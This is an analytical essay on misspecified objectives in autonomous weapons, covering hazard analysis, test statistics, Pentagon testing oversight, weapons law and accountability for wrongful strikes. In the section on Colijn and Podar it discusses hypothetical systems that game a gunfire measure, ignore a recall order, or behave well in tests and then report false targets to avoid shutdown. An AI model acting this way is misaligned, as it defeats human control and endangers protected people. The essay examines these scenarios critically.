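In an invented example, a drone needs approval for each strike. The loss to prevent is the death of a protected person, and the dangerous state is a dive towards anything other than a lawful target. The commander sets an area, a period and a target class. The operator sends "attack" or "abort", and the drone returns video, a label and a confidence score. In the third step, analysts consider four ways a command can be unsafe.

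| How the command is unsafe | Example | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends it | The operator doesn't abort when a bus pulls up beside the truck | The video has frozen, and the screen gives no sign of it |
| Someone sends it when it does harm | The operator approves an attack on an army ambulance | The label on the screen reads "army truck", and the red cross is on the far side |
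| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator approves before anyone has checked the no-strike list | The approval button works whether or not the check is complete |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The approval is still valid after the truck has driven into a market | The software never lets an approval expire |

In the ambulance row, the camera works, the recogniser gives the label it learned, and the operator follows the procedure. An analyst who only asked which parts might fail would miss the hazard. STPA is well suited to misspecification because it can find hazards that arise without any part failing. Analysts can also use it to identify inexpensive changes, such as an on-screen warning that "army truck" includes ambulances.

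In a 2023 case described in the guidebook, a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The team started after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the test flights. It found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The issues included a sometimes ambiguous handover between human and software, and a manoeuvre that was meant to make the aircraft safe but may not have been safe itself. This is one case, and the number of issues doesn't establish how many accidents they would have caused. STPA also does not produce probabilities, and its results depend heavily on who does the analysis, since a team that has never thought about army ambulances could fill in every row of the table without mentioning them.

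### Colijn and Podar's scenarios

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) apply ideas from AI safety research to weapons. They argue that the draft text from the Geneva talks relies too heavily on testing and human control. For each risk, they state an assumption and explain why it fails, and they illustrate most of the risks with an invented scenario. They report no experiments, so readers can judge the scenarios only by how plausible they are.

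One hypothetical example concerns reward hacking. A system has to reduce the enemy's presence, which its makers measure by how much gunfire it detects. It starts attacking any source of loud noise, including building sites and fireworks. Both the measure and the resulting disaster are plausible, although a detector that could tell a rifle from a firework would prevent much of the harm. A closer example of gaming the measure would be a system that attacks only where its microphones work well and ignores the guns it can't hear.

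The scenario for misgeneralisation is less convincing. In it, a surveillance drone meant to track enemy movements follows aid convoys instead, treating them as suspicious. If the drone mistook the lorries for military ones, the failure is misidentification. It would be misgeneralisation only if the drone recognised the convoy as humanitarian and followed it anyway, perhaps because every convoy in training belonged to the enemy.

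In the shutdown scenario, a system with orders to "defend at all costs" ignores a recall because it conflicts with its objective. This assumes software that weighs a recall against its other goals, and the drones in the public record appear too simple for that. In another scenario, a surveillance system behaves well in tests but, once deployed, reports false targets to avoid being shut down for poor performance. It would need detailed information about its own situation to do that, and no published evidence suggests that a drone's target-recognition software has it. Both scenarios are more plausible for general-purpose AI agents, so an army that put one in charge of targeting would have more reason to take them seriously.

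Colijn and Podar conclude that people can't reliably control autonomous weapons, but a set of scenarios can't establish a claim that strong. Cases like the ambulance do support their more modest point well, that nobody can measure what they don't know to measure. They also call for careful regulation of the classification algorithm rather than the weapon's outcomes. That would let a regulator examine the labels, but the regulator would also need to look at thresholds, orders and what the weapon hits.

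### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a drone goes through 300 trials without a single wrongful attack. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably possible, testers usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

If a drone completes about 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails in no more than about 1% of attacks. Over 10,000 attacks, a failure rate within that limit could mean up to about 100 wrongful ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000. At ten live trials a day, 30,000 would take more than eight years. A simulator could run them far more quickly, but its results would be reliable only if the simulated town closely matched real conditions.

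Even the 1% depends on the trials resembling actual use. Suppose army ambulances appear in one mission out of 200 (another invented figure), and the drone attacks every one it meets. There is a 22% chance that 300 random trials will include no ambulance, in which case the drone gets a perfect score. It would then attack about 50 ambulances in 10,000 missions. If the testers reuse the training labels, the drone will pass no matter how many ambulances it meets in the trials.

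A passed test is weaker evidence of reliability if the drone failed earlier tests. A drone that fails in 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its makers test up to ten versions, adjusting the drone after each failed test without improving it, the chance that one passes is about 40%. Readers of a clean test report therefore need to know how many tests came before it. The makers also need to test again after each retraining, which is awkward when they can adapt the model to a new city within a day.

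Testers can get much stronger evidence by choosing which situations to stage, though this only covers situations they think of. If they stage 300 encounters with army ambulances and the drone spares every one, they have shown with 95% confidence that it attacks at most 1% of the ambulances it meets. If ambulances appear in one mission out of 200, the drone would attack an ambulance in at most one mission out of 20,000.

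### Testing guidance and testing staff

American guidance on testing these systems has improved quickly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since December 2024, sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Guidebooks on testing earlier in development followed in 2025, for AI-enabled systems in February and for autonomous systems in September.

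The September guidebook describes misspecification without using the word, warning that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". It advises testers to attack the system deliberately, vary scenarios automatically, and search for the conditions at which behaviour suddenly changes. Since nobody can test everything before deployment, it recommends that monitoring continue afterwards. It also notes that users change what a weapon is for. The Air Force built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to hit stationary targets, such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. But the guidebook states that it is not a directive, so a programme office can ignore its advice.

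The Pentagon has meanwhile cut the office that independently assesses such tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop any functions the law does not require. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. The auditors found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. Some oversaw kinds of weapon in which they had no expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

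Hegseth said the Pentagon's independent test office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The services still run their own tests, and Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports former officials' view that the Pentagon's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. A misspecified objective is more likely than an aircraft's brakes to need a second opinion, because the people who wrote the requirement tend to test the weapon against it. The published figures don't show how many of the dropped programmes involve autonomous weapons.

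### Unlawful weapon or unlawful use

Lawyers first ask whether the weapon itself is unlawful or only a particular use of it. A weapon is unlawful in itself if it is bound to be indiscriminate in the circumstances it is meant for, and no commander may use such a weapon anywhere. Other weapons are lawful to own, but each attack with them must comply with the laws of war.

This test makes it hard to show that a weapon is unlawful in itself. The drone that mistakes army ambulances for trucks can still attack tanks on a front line with no ambulances, so it is probably a lawful weapon, although sending it down a road that ambulances use would be unlawful. Even a drone that attacks every person it sees might pass the test. Anti-personnel mines explode under anyone, but the states that kept them never accepted that this made them unlawful in themselves, and other states had to ban them by treaty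 in 1997. An objective would most clearly make a weapon unlawful if it had no lawful use, as when a recogniser is trained to find ambulances so that a drone can attack them. A recogniser that can't pick out military targets anywhere its makers intend it to work would also make a weapon unlawful.

Most misspecified objectives will therefore be judged by how the weapon is used, mainly under the duties of precaution in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military and don't have special protection. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. When a drone will choose its own target an hour later, planners can't verify the target in advance, so they have to check how the drone chooses targets.

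What is feasible changes as people learn. Before a drone first hits an ambulance, a planner may have no reason to doubt the label. Afterwards, the army can take trucks off the target list or keep the drone away from roads to field hospitals, and a planner who does neither has a much weaker excuse. An army that never checks what its drones hit would find it hard to argue that it had done everything feasible.

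### What a weapons review would need to see

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States, which has not joined the protocol, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States rarely publish the results of these reviews.

William Boothby, a former deputy head of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026) whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain how a system reaches its answers. The system might be giving right answers for wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later produce a disaster. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a minimum for each kind of use. That minimum would have to be high wherever force is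 involved. He also notes that a system working as designed can still do its task wrongly.

Boothby says that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong, and must test for all of them. If Holland Michel is right that some failures are impossible to anticipate, no such list exists. A reviewer could still ask for a good deal more than an accuracy figure:

- the definition of each target class, and the rule annotators followed for ambulances, wounded soldiers and civilian trucks
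- the decision threshold and the trade-off it implies
- false-alarm rates and calibration from a place like the one where the army will use the drone
- any reward function or ranking formula, with a list of the harms that have no term in it
- the results of trials that put protected people and objects in front of the drone
- what the drone does when the link fails, and who can change its settings after the review.

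None of this requires anyone to explain the internal workings of a neural network. Most of it is paperwork that a careful manufacturer would already have, and if the manufacturer can't produce the labelling rule, that is an important finding for the reviewer.

Software changes made after the review are a harder problem. A reviewer considers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon, and Boothby says a change in those circumstances calls for new legal advice. Lawyers can hardly review a model every day, but an army could decide in advance which changes need a new review, such as a new target class, a lower threshold or a move from open country to a town.

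### Who answers for a wrong objective

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. The makers would have warned that it might attack the wrong target, the commander could neither predict nor control its choice, and punishing a machine would make no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone be responsible for the deaths. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) still lists accountability gaps for commanders and operators among the main objections to autonomous weapons.

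Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics greatly overstate these gaps in responsibility. He sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between autonomous weapons and human soldiers. When an autonomous weapon kills, he argues, the person who decided to kill is whoever chose which kinds of people and objects it would target.

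That argument is persuasive when someone made the choice knowingly. An officer who puts "all men of military age" on a target list has chosen whom to target, and the drone is only the means. The argument works less well for a misspecified objective, because an annotator who labelled ambulances as trucks did not decide to kill ambulance crews and may never have heard of the drone.

Criminal law mostly deals with people who mean to do harm or know that they will. Some courts have also convicted people for recklessness, but carelessness is usually not enough for a war crime. If nobody knew about the ambulance label, probably nobody committed a war crime. Heller can fairly answer that the same holds for human error. People flew and aimed the drone in the Kabul strike, and the inspector general found no violation of the law of war. This gap for honest mistakes is old, but software that repeats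 a mistake in every copy could make it much larger.

A commander's legal position depends on what the army has told them. Boothby says that commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits set by the review or the instructions. If the reviewer discovered the ambulance problem and nobody told the brigade, the commander has a good defence and the fault lies further up the chain of command. If the brigade has already reported three burnt ambulances, a commander who launches the next drone down the same road is at least reckless. The doctrine of command responsibility, which punishes commanders who fail to prevent their subordinates' crimes, is hard to apply here because a drone can't commit a crime. The prosecutor would have to show what the commander personally did or ordered.

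The Department of Defense guidebook states that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Courts may not assign legal liability the same way. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any danger that only the contractor knew about. A company whose drone follows an approved list of target classes might well avoid liability on those grounds, because the drone did what the specification required.

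States are easier to hold responsible because nobody has to prove what an individual was thinking. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. There still has to be a violation, and governments often prefer to pay without admitting one. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. Such payments help families but don't require anyone to find the faulty label.

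### Heller on human judgement

Heller's main argument is that critics who want to keep people in control compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, is immune to fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research have found no such person, least of all in combat. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have. He also thinks that compassion is irrelevant to legal compliance and sometimes leads to bad results. The objection he finds most persuasive is that weapons which spare soldiers and civilians could make it easier for democracies to go to war.

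Many critics overrate human judgement. The crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification, and the analysts in Kabul watched the wrong car for eight hours. Boothby partly answers this point by arguing that people can explain their mistakes and learn from them, while it may be impossible to find out in time what went wrong inside an AI. That holds for a strange output from a neural network, but a faulty labelling rule is easier to find and correct than a pilot's prejudice, provided somebody kept a record of the rule.

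Heller's forecast is the weaker part of his case. He may well be right that better sensors and models will reduce misidentification, but they won't correct an objective that leaves something out. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", and any certificate would depend on the tests and reviews described above. A certificate based on 300 clean trials, from an office with half its former staff, would provide little assurance.

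### Finding the cause after a strike

In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) sorts self-driving car crashes in San Francisco into missed detections, possible false detections, planning mistakes and unexpected actions by others. She could do this because American regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while the car is driving itself. Armies have no comparable duty to publish their drones' mistakes. Her categories also suit a field in which everyone agrees that a crash is bad. If a drone destroys an army ambulance, investigators have to consider that the drone did what its specification required, or that someone wanted the ambulance hit.

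Researchers and lawyers would need the last images, the class and score the drone recorded, the software version, the threshold, the labelling rules, the orders, and a record of what the operator saw. An attack drone destroys much of this on impact. But it is very easy to keep a copy of the model and the mission settings at launch, and a scout drone or a working link may have saved some of the video.

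With the recorded images, investigators can rerun the same model and change one thing at a time. They can also show the recorded screen to other operators. If most of them approve the strike too, the fault lies in the display or the training more than in the operator on duty. This test matters because operator error is the most convenient explanation for everyone else involved.

A mistaken strike can have several causes, as when Patriot's criteria were too broad and its crew had learned to trust them. A single strike may leave too little evidence to separate the causes, in which case investigators will have to compare it with other strikes by the same type of drone.

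| Cause | What the records would show | What would tell it from the others | Unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | The class is wrong by the labelling rules, such as "rocket launcher" for a tractor | A clearer image of the same object gets the right class | Yes |
| Misspecification | The class is right by the labelling rules, or the formula has no term for the harm | Clearer images change nothing, every copy attacks the same kind of object, and correcting the rule or formula stops it | Yes, unless the commander knew and accepted it |
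| Misgeneralisation | The labels and reward are correct, and the drone recognised a civilian bus but attacked it anyway | In a simulator, the attacks follow something that went with targets in training, such as being on the main road | Yes |
| Operator error | The correct information was on the screen, or the operator entered the wrong area | With the right input the same drone spares the object, and most other operators refuse the strike | Yes |
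| Unlawful orders | Orders or messages name the protected target or accept attacks on it | The attacks recur across crews and types of weapon, and superiors who know of them do nothing | No |
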